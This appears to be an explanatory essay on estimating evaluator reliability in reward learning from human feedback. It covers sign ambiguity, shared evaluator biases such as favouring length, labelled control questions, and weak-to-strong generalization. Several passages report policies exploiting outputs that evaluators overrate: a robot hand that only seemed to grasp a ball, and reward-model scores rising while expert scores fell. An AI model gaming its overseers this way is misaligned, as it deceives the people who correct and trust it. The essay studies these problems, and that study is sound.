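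## Why reliability and quality cannot be fully separated

In the scaled model, the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B depends only on the product α·(r(A) − r(B)). Flipping the sign of every score and every trust parameter leaves each product unchanged, so the flipped solution fits any set of votes exactly as well as the original. The same sign ambiguity appeared in the agreement calculation, but it matters more in a reward model because developers then train a policy on the scores.

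Suppose answer A to the South African question is one point better than answer B, and three evaluators with different reliabilities compare them.

| | Original solution | Reversed solution |
|---|---|---|
| r(A) − r(B) | 1 | −1 |
| Trust in the three evaluators | 1, 0.5, −1 | −1, −0.5, 1 |
| Predicted share of votes for A from each | 73%, 62%, 27% | 73%, 62%, 27% |
| Policy's odds of giving A rather than B, if they started equal (β = 1) | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 2.7 |

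Collecting more votes would not help, since both solutions predict the same votes. Hosseini and colleagues stress that the reversed reward makes the policy pursue the opposite goal. In their robot setting, the policy also produces the movements that evaluators compare next, so an early reversal affects all the data that follows. A developer who read a few outputs would soon notice if a chatbot always preferred the wrong president, but only by using knowledge that the votes don't contain.

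### What unlimited votes can determine

Hosseini and colleagues prove a theorem about how much of the solution the votes do fix. It has two conditions, and both leave out evaluators whose trust is zero:

- **Linked outputs.** Draw a line between two outputs whenever some evaluator has compared them. It must be possible to travel along these lines from any output to any other.
- **Linked evaluators.** Draw a line between two evaluators whenever they have judged the same pair, provided that the two outputs differ in reward. It must be possible to travel from any evaluator to any other.

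If both hold, any two solutions that predict the same probabilities satisfy, for some number a other than zero and some number b:

r′ = a·r + b and α′ = α / a

If two solutions give the same probabilities, they also give the same products of trust and reward difference. For each evaluator, every reward difference in the new solution is then the old difference times a fixed number, the evaluator's old trust divided by their new trust. Two evaluators who share a pair must have the same multiplier, because the new difference for that pair can have only one value. The links between evaluators mean that everyone has this same multiplier, and the links between outputs allow the differences to be added up from any output to any other.

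A small case shows what goes wrong without a shared pair. Evaluator 1 compares only A and B and chooses A 73% of the time. Evaluator 2 compares only B and C and chooses B 73% of the time. The outputs are linked, but the evaluators are not, and all three of these solutions fit perfectly:

| Trust in evaluator 1 | Trust in evaluator 2 | r(A), r(B), r(C) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | A, B, C |
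| 1 | 0.5 | 3, 2, 0 | A, B, C |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 2 | C, A, B |

If evaluator 2 also compares A with B and chooses A 73% of the time, the two evaluators must have equal trust, and only the first row fits the votes. The condition is stronger than necessary, however, because the votes also determined relative trust in the earlier example, where the two evaluators never judged the same pair.

The remaining freedom in b is harmless because only reward differences matter. The size of a is nearly harmless, since a developer can make up for it when choosing how strongly training favours high scores. TriTrust-PBRL's limit on trust values removes the freedom in size anyway, and a corollary confirms that a can then only be 1 or −1. Neither the developer's adjustment nor the limit settles the sign of a.

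The theorem assumes that the learner has the exact probabilities, which takes unlimited votes, and that the scaled model describes how people choose. If the links between sets of answers break, the sign of the rewards must also be settled separately for each set. Suppose separate groups of people judge answers about politics, cookery and travel, and nothing carries over between the subjects. The rewards for each subject could then be correct or reversed, which gives eight combinations. A chatbot that gives good answers about politics and bad ones about cookery is harder to notice than one that is wrong about everything.

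### How algorithms choose a sign

Centring and rescaling the rewards in BoRaEM does not fix their sign, although Shejole and colleagues write that it "selects a unique representative solution". For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have the same average and spread as rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

Of the steps described, only the starting point favours one sign. Every evaluator begins with a trust of 0.8 and every item with a reward of zero. The first reward update therefore counts everyone's votes equally, so items that win more comparisons than they lose tend to move up. The majority thus sets the direction, much as it does in TriTrust-PBRL. The published pseudocode updates trust before rewards, but with all rewards at zero, that would set every trust value to zero and the algorithm would make no progress, so the software presumably updates rewards first.

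One reported result is hard to reconcile with this. Shejole and colleagues find that starting every evaluator at a negative trust value performs identically to starting them at the matching positive value, which they attribute to the likelihood staying the same when the signs of trust and reward both flip. That explains why the two solutions fit the votes equally well, but not why they are equally accurate against known answers, because a ranking that orders 79% of pairs correctly orders about 21% correctly when reversed. The equal accuracy would have to come from something the paper does not describe, such as reversing the ranking before scoring it.

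Hosseini and colleagues are more explicit about what their method relies on. They compare starting the network from zero scores, as their method does, with starting it from large random scores. Random scores rank the movements arbitrarily before anyone has voted, so evaluators who happen to agree with that ranking gain trust first. Their votes then reinforce the ranking, and in simulations this start often led to the reversed solution. The zero start follows the larger group, which they call "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

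The reliable-majority condition is therefore an assumption, and the algorithm's output cannot confirm it. If three of four evaluators agree with one another and the fourth consistently disagrees, the votes look the same whether the three are reliable and the fourth is reversed, or the three are reversed and the fourth is reliable. Either way, the algorithm reports three positive trust values and one negative. These values are not evidence that most of the pool is reliable, because the algorithm assigns their signs by assuming that it is.

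While all scores are zero, each vote pushes them with equal force, so their initial direction depends on the number of right votes minus wrong votes, not on the number of reliable evaluators. If three evaluators are right 60% of the time and a fourth is always wrong, the three contribute 0.2 each per vote and the fourth contributes −1. The total is −0.4, so the scores first move in the wrong direction even though three of the four evaluators are usually right. One usually wrong evaluator who casts far more votes than the others could have the same effect. In the main simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, reliable and reversed evaluators are equally consistent and cast the same number of votes, so counting people is enough. Random evaluators add nothing on average, so the scores can still start in the right direction when most of the pool is guessing.

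The assumption that most evaluators are reliable is more plausible for some questions than others. Few people asked to choose the better answer would deliberately choose the worse one, and most can tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one. But the assumption is much less safe when a misconception is widespread or a persuasive wrong answer is hard to check. So the same evaluators can be mostly reliable on one set of outputs and mostly unreliable on another.

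### When evaluators make the same mistake

Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 always pick the longer answer, which happens to be the better one 60% of the time. Evaluator 3 judges quality independently and is right 90% of the time. Evaluators 1 and 2 agree on every comparison, so m12 = 1. Each of them agrees with evaluator 3 in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons, so m13 = m23 = 0.16. The formula from the previous section gives:

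c1² = m12 · m13 / m23 = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1

With the plus sign, c1 = c2 = 1 and c3 = 0.16, which convert to these accuracies:

| Evaluator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 58% | 58% |

The last two columns are identical. Length perfectly explains the pattern of agreement, so the method recovers exactly how often each person picks the longer answer. The method cannot determine from the votes alone that the hidden answer it found is "which is longer" rather than "which is better". A learner that weights votes by these estimates ignores evaluator 3 and is right about which answer is better 60% of the time.

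Only the assumption that evaluators 1 and 2 make independent mistakes failed. Evaluator 3's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so the equations for m13 and m23 hold, but m12 = c1·c2 does not. If evaluators 1 and 2 made independent mistakes, they would agree on 52% of comparisons and m12 would be 0.04 instead of 1. The method counts the extra agreement as skill.

With three evaluators the error is undetectable, because some set of three accuracies will fit the three agreement rates unless the fitted values are impossible. A fourth evaluator allows a check. If all mistakes are independent, m12 · m34 must equal m13 · m24, because both equal the product of the same four rescaled accuracies. If evaluator 4 is independent and as good as evaluator 3, the products are 0.64 and 0.026, so a developer can see that no single hidden answer accounts for all the votes. The check does not show which pair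 of evaluators follows quality, and neither does how often each pair agrees, since the two who follow length agree with each other more often than the two who follow quality.

Outnumbering the evaluators who share a mistake doesn't always solve the problem. With a fifth evaluator, three independent people with 90% accuracy outnumber the two who follow length. But in the version of Dawid and Skene's model with one accuracy per person, the explanation based on length still fits better, even with unlimited votes. It gives the votes an average log-probability of −2.73 per comparison, compared with about −2.92 for the best explanation near the truth. EM that starts from vote shares ends up close to the true accuracies because the majority vote puts its starting point nearby, but a more thorough search for the best fit would have found the wrong answer. With four independent evaluators, the truth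 becomes the better fit.

A reward model is at least as vulnerable to this problem. A network can easily learn length, which perfectly predicts the choices of evaluators 1 and 2, so the fitted reward for extra length keeps growing. A tiny trust parameter is then enough to explain evaluator 3's small preference for longer answers, and the one person who judges quality loses nearly all influence.

Adding a bias term to a model helps only when evaluators differ in that bias. Suppose every evaluator adds two points to long answers. BARP, which has a bias term for groups of items, would predict the same votes if long answers were truly two points better and nobody were biased. From votes alone, it can learn that one evaluator favours length more than another, but not how much of the preference all evaluators share is a mistake.

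### Random error and systematic error

Majority voting reduces random error but not errors that evaluators share. If 101 evaluators are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding another thousand evaluators like them doesn't improve that.

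Training a network has a similar averaging effect even when each comparison gets only one vote. If the mistakes are random, the network can't predict which votes are wrong, so the best it can do on any pair is to predict the better answer. It can end up far more accurate than the people who trained it. But if the mistakes depend on answer length, the network can easily predict them, and it will reproduce them if it fits the votes well.

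Researchers disagree about how reassuring this tolerance of noise is. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits still did well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. The networks also tolerated errors that favoured easily confused digits. Optimists conclude that biased ratings should make a reward model less accurate but not ruin it. Language models also learn a great deal from ordinary text before they are rated, so the ratings adjust existing knowledge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that large models trained on the labels of a smaller, less accurate model often outperformed it.

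Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of current approaches to AI safety, argues the opposite in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He says evaluators' errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too. Critics of the optimistic reading add that the digit experiments kept the correct label at least as common as any single wrong one. When the most common wrong label became as frequent as the correct one, accuracy fell from near 90% to about 50%. The worrying cases for AI feedback are those where most people choose the wrong answer.

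The results on weak supervision can also support either side. On a rough reading of the published plots for language tasks, the small teacher model was right about 60% of the time, and a mid-sized student rejected about one in ten of the teacher's correct labels and copied about seven in ten of its mistakes. At that size, the student would get 34 of every 100 answers wrong, 28 of them by copying the teacher. But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, which one would not expect from the critics' argument.

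Both sides could accept that a network usually recovers the right answer when errors are scattered and the right answer is still the most common one. They disagree about how often people's judgements of AI outputs meet that condition, and how far a network's earlier learning can override the judgements when they don't. Experiments that measure success by asking people similar to the original evaluators to rate the results can't settle this, because those people would approve of the same mistakes. The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point also offers little protection against a bias such as a preference for long answers, because long answers were never improbable for the starting policy.

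### How general is the problem?

The sign ambiguity and the shared-error example are special cases of a wider problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask whether an observer can infer from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how irrational the person is. They split any explanation of behaviour into a reward, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions. Someone who always picks the longer answer might like long answers and choose perfectly, prefer short answers and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing in particular and pick the longer one out of habit.

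"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help. A wrong explanation, such as that a person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, is about as simple as any that fits, and probably simpler than the true account of a person with real goals and human failings. The observer therefore has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

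Checking evaluators against one another gets around this argument only if the learner assumes that everyone is judging the same quality and that each person's judgments depart from it only through the single number α. Under those assumptions and the links described above, the votes leave only the sign in serious doubt. Without the first assumption, the learner can explain every vote by personal taste, and nobody is unreliable. Without the second, it can explain any vote under any reward. For example, if 73% of evaluators prefer A, then either A is better and they are right 73% of the time on this pair, or B is better and they are right 27% of the time.

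This complicates the objection by Liu and colleagues that one trust parameter can't express reliability that varies by subject. People's reliability does vary by subject, but each extra degree of freedom in the reliability model makes mistakes harder to detect. GLAD, the model for image labels, illustrates the tradeoff. It allows only positive values for an image's easiness, which rules out images that mislead skilled workers more than unskilled ones. Trick questions do have this effect, but if easiness could be negative, the model could reverse the label of any image by making its easiness negative, and the votes would no longer determine any label.

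Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* about an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each, where some observations may be false. The agent's regret is the true reward it could have earned minus the true reward it did earn. If nothing limits the possible rewards and corruptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

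The argument again uses a reversal. Suppose the true reward of each state lies between 0 and 1. For every world with a given set of true rewards and corruption, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption produces the same observations. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If it earns an average of g in the original world, where the best possible average is M and the worst is m, its regret is M − g in that world and g − m in the reversed one. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

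In the worst case, the result also holds for evaluators, but this matters less to a developer who knows something about them. More usefully, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true rewards if it receives reports about each state from several others. Either one of the reporting states must be known to be safe, or more than 2q states must report, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones. Evaluators can take the place of the reporting states. If up to two evaluators may be wrong about an output, five have to judge it, so that the three or more who are right outvote the rest.

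This again requires a reliable majority, but for each output separately, and it counts every error, not just systematic opposition. In the length example, evaluators 1 and 2 are corrupt whenever the shorter answer is better, so five evaluators are required and there are only three. The theorem also assumes that uncorrupted reports contain no random mistakes, but people do make them, so a real pool would have to be even larger.

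In their setting, an agent that seeks high observed reward is also drawn to states where the observation is falsely high, which a fixed trust parameter does not capture. A policy that learns from human approval is likewise drawn to outputs that evaluators overrate, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where training raised the error rate of the people checking the answers. A trust value estimated from early outputs may therefore be too high by the end of training, even if the evaluator has not changed.

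### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Since assumptions about people's mistakes are unavoidable, one response is to make them detailed and explicit. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that a learner should model what the evaluator thinks the AI did. The paper cites a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, watching on video, approved when the hand was in front of the ball and only looked as if it was holding it. An ordinary reward model learns from this approval that the hand should hover there. A learner that models the evaluators' belief that they saw a grasp can credit their approval to grasping instead.

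The mathematical model represents each AI behaviour by the strengths of certain features. The evaluator attaches a fixed weight to each feature. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its actual feature strengths, each multiplied by its weight. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum calculated with the strengths they believe are present. If the learner knows both sets of strengths, each piece of feedback gives one linear equation in which only the weights are unknown.

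In one example, an evaluator reviews four blocks of code, where the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and sees only valid code. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then zero in all four equations, so its weight could be anything, and a learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are valuable without contradicting any feedback.

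Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives the valid code with the missed vulnerability a score of 1 and the valid code with the noticed one a score of −2. Validity then has a weight of 1 and a vulnerability has a weight of −3. The learner can infer that the true value of the block with the missed vulnerability is 1 − 3 = −2. This corrects a judgement that the evaluator never revised, which neither discounting nor reversing their votes could do.

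In general, Lang and Forré show that feedback determines the true values if every feature combination that can really occur can be produced by scaling and adding the combinations that evaluators believe they see. Prior knowledge can make up for missing combinations. In another example, a child rates stories to reveal which features she likes. Her ratings of three stories are enough to determine four weights if the learner already knows that the child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

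The learner must know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in the AI's behaviour and what the evaluator believed each time. The main theory also assumes that people report numerical scores, and an appendix extends it to comparisons only in a special case. Lang and Forré point out that a belief model can be trivially correct. It could have a single feature, "goodness", with the true and believed amounts filled in, but anyone able to specify that model would already know how good the behaviour is. The approach is useful only when it's easier to know what people perceive than to know what is good.

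Nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but a model that "covers" the true one can be enough. A developer's model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows, and it may be much larger. If it also leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it to recover the correct values. These two requirements are in tension, because a model flexible enough to cover many possible beliefs needs more varied feedback to remove the ambiguity.

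One proposal for the covering model is to use the internal representations of large AI models, which other researchers have had some success in translating into concepts that people understand. The proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments. It also requires the AI to internally represent the vulnerability that the evaluator missed, in a form that the learner can read.

Their theory describes one evaluator, but its equations suggest that a diverse pool could help. If two evaluators weight the features the same way but only one notices vulnerabilities, that person's feedback can reveal the weight on vulnerabilities, which the other's feedback leaves undetermined. In the example with length, if a learner knew that evaluators 1 and 2 take length as a sign of accuracy, it could treat their votes as evidence that they value accuracy. It could then use evaluator 3's votes, or a few labelled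 examples, to learn which answers are accurate.

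## What labelled examples add

Labelled examples can resolve the sign ambiguity and measure how reliable each evaluator is. Resolving the sign takes a handful of examples, while measuring one evaluator's accuracy can take hundreds.

### Settling the sign

The agreement rates of the original three evaluators fitted accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, but also 10%, 20% and 40%. The probability that all three answer one labelled comparison correctly is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 with the first set of accuracies and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008 with the second. If both sets were equally likely beforehand, three correct answers make the odds 54 to 1 that the evaluators are usually right.

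A single labelled comparison can still mislead, because even evaluator 1 gets one in ten wrong. But each one multiplies the odds of the correct interpretation by a geometric average of about 14, so three typically give odds near 3,000 to 1.

A developer can add the labelled comparisons to the reward model's training data as votes from an extra evaluator whose trust parameter stays fixed at a positive value. The reversed solution then fits worse than the correct one, because it predicts that the right answers will lose. This settles the sign only for outputs whose scores are linked to that of a labelled output. If nothing carries over between politics, cookery and travel, a labelled example about a president's name settles the sign only for politics, and cookery and travel each need their own labelled examples.

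### Measuring one evaluator's accuracy

If an evaluator answers n labelled comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that their measured accuracy is off by more than t:

chance of a larger error ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, t is 0.1 and the chance is 0.05, so n = ln(40) / 0.02, or about 185 comparisons. An error of at most 5 points requires 738. The bound is conservative because it holds for any accuracy. A normal approximation suggests that about 35 comparisons are enough for someone who is right 90% of the time, and about 96 for someone who guesses. A developer can give everyone the same 185 comparisons, but a pool of 100 evaluators would still make 18,500 judgements on questions whose answers the developer already has.

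Screening out guessers takes fewer labelled examples than estimating each evaluator's accuracy. With ten labelled comparisons and a pass mark of eight, about 5% of guessers pass and about 7% of evaluators with 90% accuracy fail. The same test passes 68% of evaluators with 80% accuracy, so it screens out most guessers but is a poor guide to how much weight to give those who pass.

### Combining labels with agreement

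A learner that also uses agreement needs fewer labels. In Dawid and Skene's method, the developer sets the probability of the known answer to 1, and the E-step never revises it. In the earlier example with five comparisons, EM ended with accuracies of 100% for Y, 80% for X and 60% for Z. If the developer knows that the right answer to comparison 5 is A, which only X chose, EM ends at 100% for X, 80% for Y and 40% for Z. The label also changes how the learner weighs the votes on the other four comparisons. With so few votes, one wrong label would harm the estimates as much as a correct one improves them.

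In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out how many labelled questions are enough when each worker can answer only a limited number. They studied numerical estimates, such as the prices of household goods. In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise. Each worker answers ℓ questions, k of which are control questions with known answers.

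The simpler of their two methods estimates each worker's bias from the control questions alone, then subtracts it from their other answers. The expected squared error for a question that r workers answer is:

error = (σ² / r) · (1 + 1/k)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. More control questions reduce the second factor, but they also use up answers, which reduces r because r is proportional to ℓ − k. The best k is approximately the square root of ℓ, and with 100 questions per worker it is 9. With either 1 or 50 control questions, the error would be about two-thirds above the minimum. When the biases are unknown, the developer uses nine of each worker's answers on control questions, and the remaining uncertainty about the biases increases the error as much as losing nine more answers would.

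The other method estimates the biases and the unknown values together, as EM does. The best number of control questions per worker then falls to about ℓ/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled questions. This result assumes random assignment and as many workers as questions. With 100 answers per worker and 10,000 questions, one control question each is enough. Answers to shared questions already show how the workers' biases differ, so control questions are needed only to estimate how far the whole group is off. The 10,000 control answers estimate that single number very precisely. This group error plays the same role as the sign in a reward model.

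The saving depends on modelling people's mistakes correctly. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated workers with personal biases and analysed the answers with a model that assumed no bias, the combined method needed almost half of all answers to be on control questions. Even then, it did worse than scoring workers on control questions alone. In their data from real people, all 155 students who estimated the prices of 80 household items tended to guess too low, an error that comparing their answers with each other cannot reveal. The 386 people who forecast American football results had no common bias, but some were much noisier than others. A model suited to one group did worse on the other, and a developer would have needed known answers to discover which model to use.

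These formulas don't carry over exactly to comparisons, where an answer is one of two choices. But a few labels are probably still enough when the model of evaluators is right, and many more are probably still needed when it isn't.

### Which examples to label

In the earlier example of shared error, evaluators 1 and 2 always choose the longer answer and evaluator 3 judges quality. Their scores on labelled comparisons depend on which comparisons the developer labels:

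| Labelled comparisons | Evaluators 1 and 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is always better | 100% | 90% |
| Longer answer is always worse | 0% | 90% |
| Random sample | 60% | 90% |

When the longer answer is better, an evaluator who always picks the longer answer is only 1.1 times as likely to choose correctly as one with 90% accuracy. Ten correct choices give odds of less than 3 to 1 that the evaluator is following length. When the longer answer is worse, one mistake gives odds of 10 to 1 and two give 100 to 1. If the longer answer were better in every labelled example, the bias would go undetected and the two biased evaluators would rank first.

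Developers can easily build, by accident, a labelled set that catches inattentive evaluators but misses an error that evaluators share. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend control questions whose answers are highly certain and whose format resembles ordinary questions. These make sense for catching people who don't read, since an attentive person should never fail and nobody should be able to spot the test. But when the answer is highly certain, the better output is often more accurate, clearer and more thorough, so an evaluator who judges by only one of these qualities will pass. To expose a shared error, a developer needs pairs in which the superficial cue favours the worse output, and these are harder to label with certainty.

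The mix of labels matters too. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier study in which workers sorted items by relevance. A control set with equal numbers of each answer gave the best results. They also warn that workers learn to recognise the control questions if the set is small and the questions repeat.

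Pairs on which the evaluators disagree are good ones to label. Evaluator 3 disagrees with evaluators 1 and 2 on 42% of comparisons. Evaluator 3 is right in 86% of these, but the solution based on length implies that evaluator 3 is wrong in all of them. Labelling two or three would almost certainly show the developer that the solution is false. This approach fails if all the evaluators have the same bias, because then they don't disagree.

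A developer who doesn't know what bias to look for has to label a random sample of the outputs the reward model will score. If evaluators share a mistake on 2% of comparisons, the developer has to label about 150 to have a 95% chance of including at least one with that mistake. Rarer mistakes require larger samples, whatever their cause.

The outputs that need labels also change during training, since a policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments. The reward model was another copy of Haiku, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. Training against the Haiku reward model alone achieved at most 39% of the improvement from training on the expert's own scores, after which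 the expert's scores began to fall even though the reward model's kept rising. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model on new expert feedback about the policy's latest plans, they matched the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgements. With a smaller model that wrote short stories, they needed a third as many.

In the story experiment, Ye and Benton also tried choosing which outputs the expert should review. Picking those on which the reward model's scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking at random. Careful choice may matter more in other settings, because they used these examples only to write grading instructions, and each set of instructions could use only five or ten. Their expert was also an AI model with consistent standards, which is easier to imitate than a panel of people.

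### When most evaluators are unreliable

A reliable majority is not strictly necessary if the developer has some labels. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant proved this for a general learning problem in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). In their setting, a fraction α of a large set of data points come independently from the distribution the learner wants to understand, and the rest can be anything, including points an adversary chose to deceive the learner.

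If α, the fraction of good points, is one half or less, no method can always find the right answer, because the bad points can perfectly imitate the good ones in a different place. But the learner can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. This is because bad points that resemble the good ones shift the answer only a little, while those that differ a lot form separate clusters, and the learner can treat each cluster as a possible answer. If 30% of the points are good, at most three separate clusters can be that large.

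The learner can then use labelled data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which the learner also has a few points known to come from the right distribution. The number of verified points needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Roughly, each point can rule out a fixed share of the remaining candidates, so doubling the list requires only a constant number of extra points.

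If the learner is estimating the average of the good points, and their spread in any direction is at most σ, the list is guaranteed only to contain an answer within about σ/√α of that average, where α is the fraction of points that are good, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error can be about 2σ if a quarter of the points are good, and about 5σ if 4% are. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this error, because bad points can stay close enough to the good ones to escape detection. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that learners built on the early list methods inherited their inaccuracy, and that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question. The verified points must also come from the same distribution as the good data, so unusually easy labelled examples do not qualify.

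Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar applied the idea to people in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016). A large group of raters scores a large set of items, and a manager wants to find the best ones, say the top 10%. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning their mistakes are independent and they agree with the manager about which items are substantially better, though they may be harsher or more lenient. The other raters can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

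The first of the algorithm's two steps fills in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, marking the items that each rater would put in the top 10%. Each rater scores only a few items, so the algorithm has to guess most of the table. It can do this because reliable raters have nearly identical rows, and it favours tables in which many rows are similar. The algorithm also limits the number of marks in each row. Otherwise, a spammer who gave half the items top scores would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only a few.

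In the second step, the manager rates a small random sample of items. The algorithm keeps the rows that agree best with these ratings and combines them to choose the final set. The manager's ratings are essential when α is below one half, because without them a dishonest group could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but with the items shuffled, and it would be impossible to tell from the raters' data which group was honest.

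Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below that of the true best set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the manager's work nor each rater's work grows with the number of items, as long as the number of raters grows too. The manager needs roughly 1/(βε²) ratings, where β is the share of items to select, and each rater needs roughly 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of raters who are reliable. Selecting the top 10% of items with an error of 0.1 and 30% reliable raters would take about 1,000 ratings from the manager and 3.7 million from each rater, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for raters can probably be reduced, but that the manager's is close to the minimum possible. The theorem is therefore evidence that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but it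 requires too many ratings to be a practical procedure.

The assumption of independent mistakes now applies only to the reliable group. In the length example, the evaluators who follow length count as unreliable, so they may share any bias. If every evaluator follows length, however, α is zero and only the manager's own ratings are left. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the approach to simple classifiers that learn from crowd labels.

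### Substitutes for labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for other evidence of which evaluators are reliable. One source is a known difference in quality between two AI models. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) consider chatbot users who see two answers and click on the one they prefer. Developers can't add control questions to these conversations, because the users choose the questions. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one of which is known to be better.

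Suppose attentive people prefer model A's answer with probability μ. Each user j has an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and chooses model A's answer with probability:

P(user j chooses A) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

If μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a careless one 50%. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then how attentive each one probably is, without using the content of any answer. The resulting estimates are imprecise. Fifty clicks give a user's share of choices for A to within about 7 percentage points, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.3 in attentiveness when μ = 0.74.

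The clicks alone can't determine both μ and η, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with attentiveness 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known, and suggest that a developer estimate it from a few tens of comparisons that experts have judged. This small set of labelled examples is enough for the whole pool.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, using an existing reward model to stand in for a fully attentive person. They trained a chatbot on the clicks of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and compared it with one trained on everybody's clicks:

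| Share of attentive choices for the better model (μ) | Win rate over the untrained chatbot, all users | Most attentive 80%, as estimated | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The benefit disappears when the two models are equally good, since attentive and careless users then choose A equally often. The limits on η exclude users who deliberately choose the worse answer. The main analysis also assumes μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user who mostly asks about subjects in which model B is stronger would look careless. Nor does the method protect against shared bias. If model A usually writes the longer answer, someone who always clicks on the longer one will look at least as attentive as a careful reader.

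Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed another substitute in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers a question and predicts how many people will choose each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular.

Suppose we ask a group whether Jacob Zuma is still the president of South Africa, and 60% say yes. Those who say yes expect 90% to agree with them. Those who say no know that he left office and that many people missed the news, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. Only 60% actually say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

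This method gives the right answer when most people are wrong, without labels or any record of how people answered other questions. Prelec and colleagues prove that it selects the best answer under assumptions about voters where picking the most popular or the most confident answer would fail. MIT News reported that in tests on subjects including state capitals, medical diagnoses and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. But evaluators must make an extra prediction for every question, and the method relies on the informed minority knowing what the majority gets wrong. If evaluators all choose the longer answer and expect everyone else to do the same, their predictions will be accurate and no answer will be surprisingly popular.

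A third substitute is what a language model has already learned from ordinary text. Burns and colleagues found that large models often outperformed the weaker models that taught them. They measured the improvement as a share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. If the teacher is right 65% of the time and a student with correct labels would be right 75% of the time, a student that recovers 20% of the gap is right 67% of the time.

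This works least well for reward models. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks, but rarely more than 20% when they learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues raised that share by about 10–20% by first training the student to continue the text of the conversations, without labels. This may have made the student's existing knowledge about good answers easier to draw on. They could measure the gain only because they had correct labels to compare with.

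*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a mathematical explanation for the case in which the models predict numbers. Under suitable conditions, including that the student is able to represent the truth, the following holds:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

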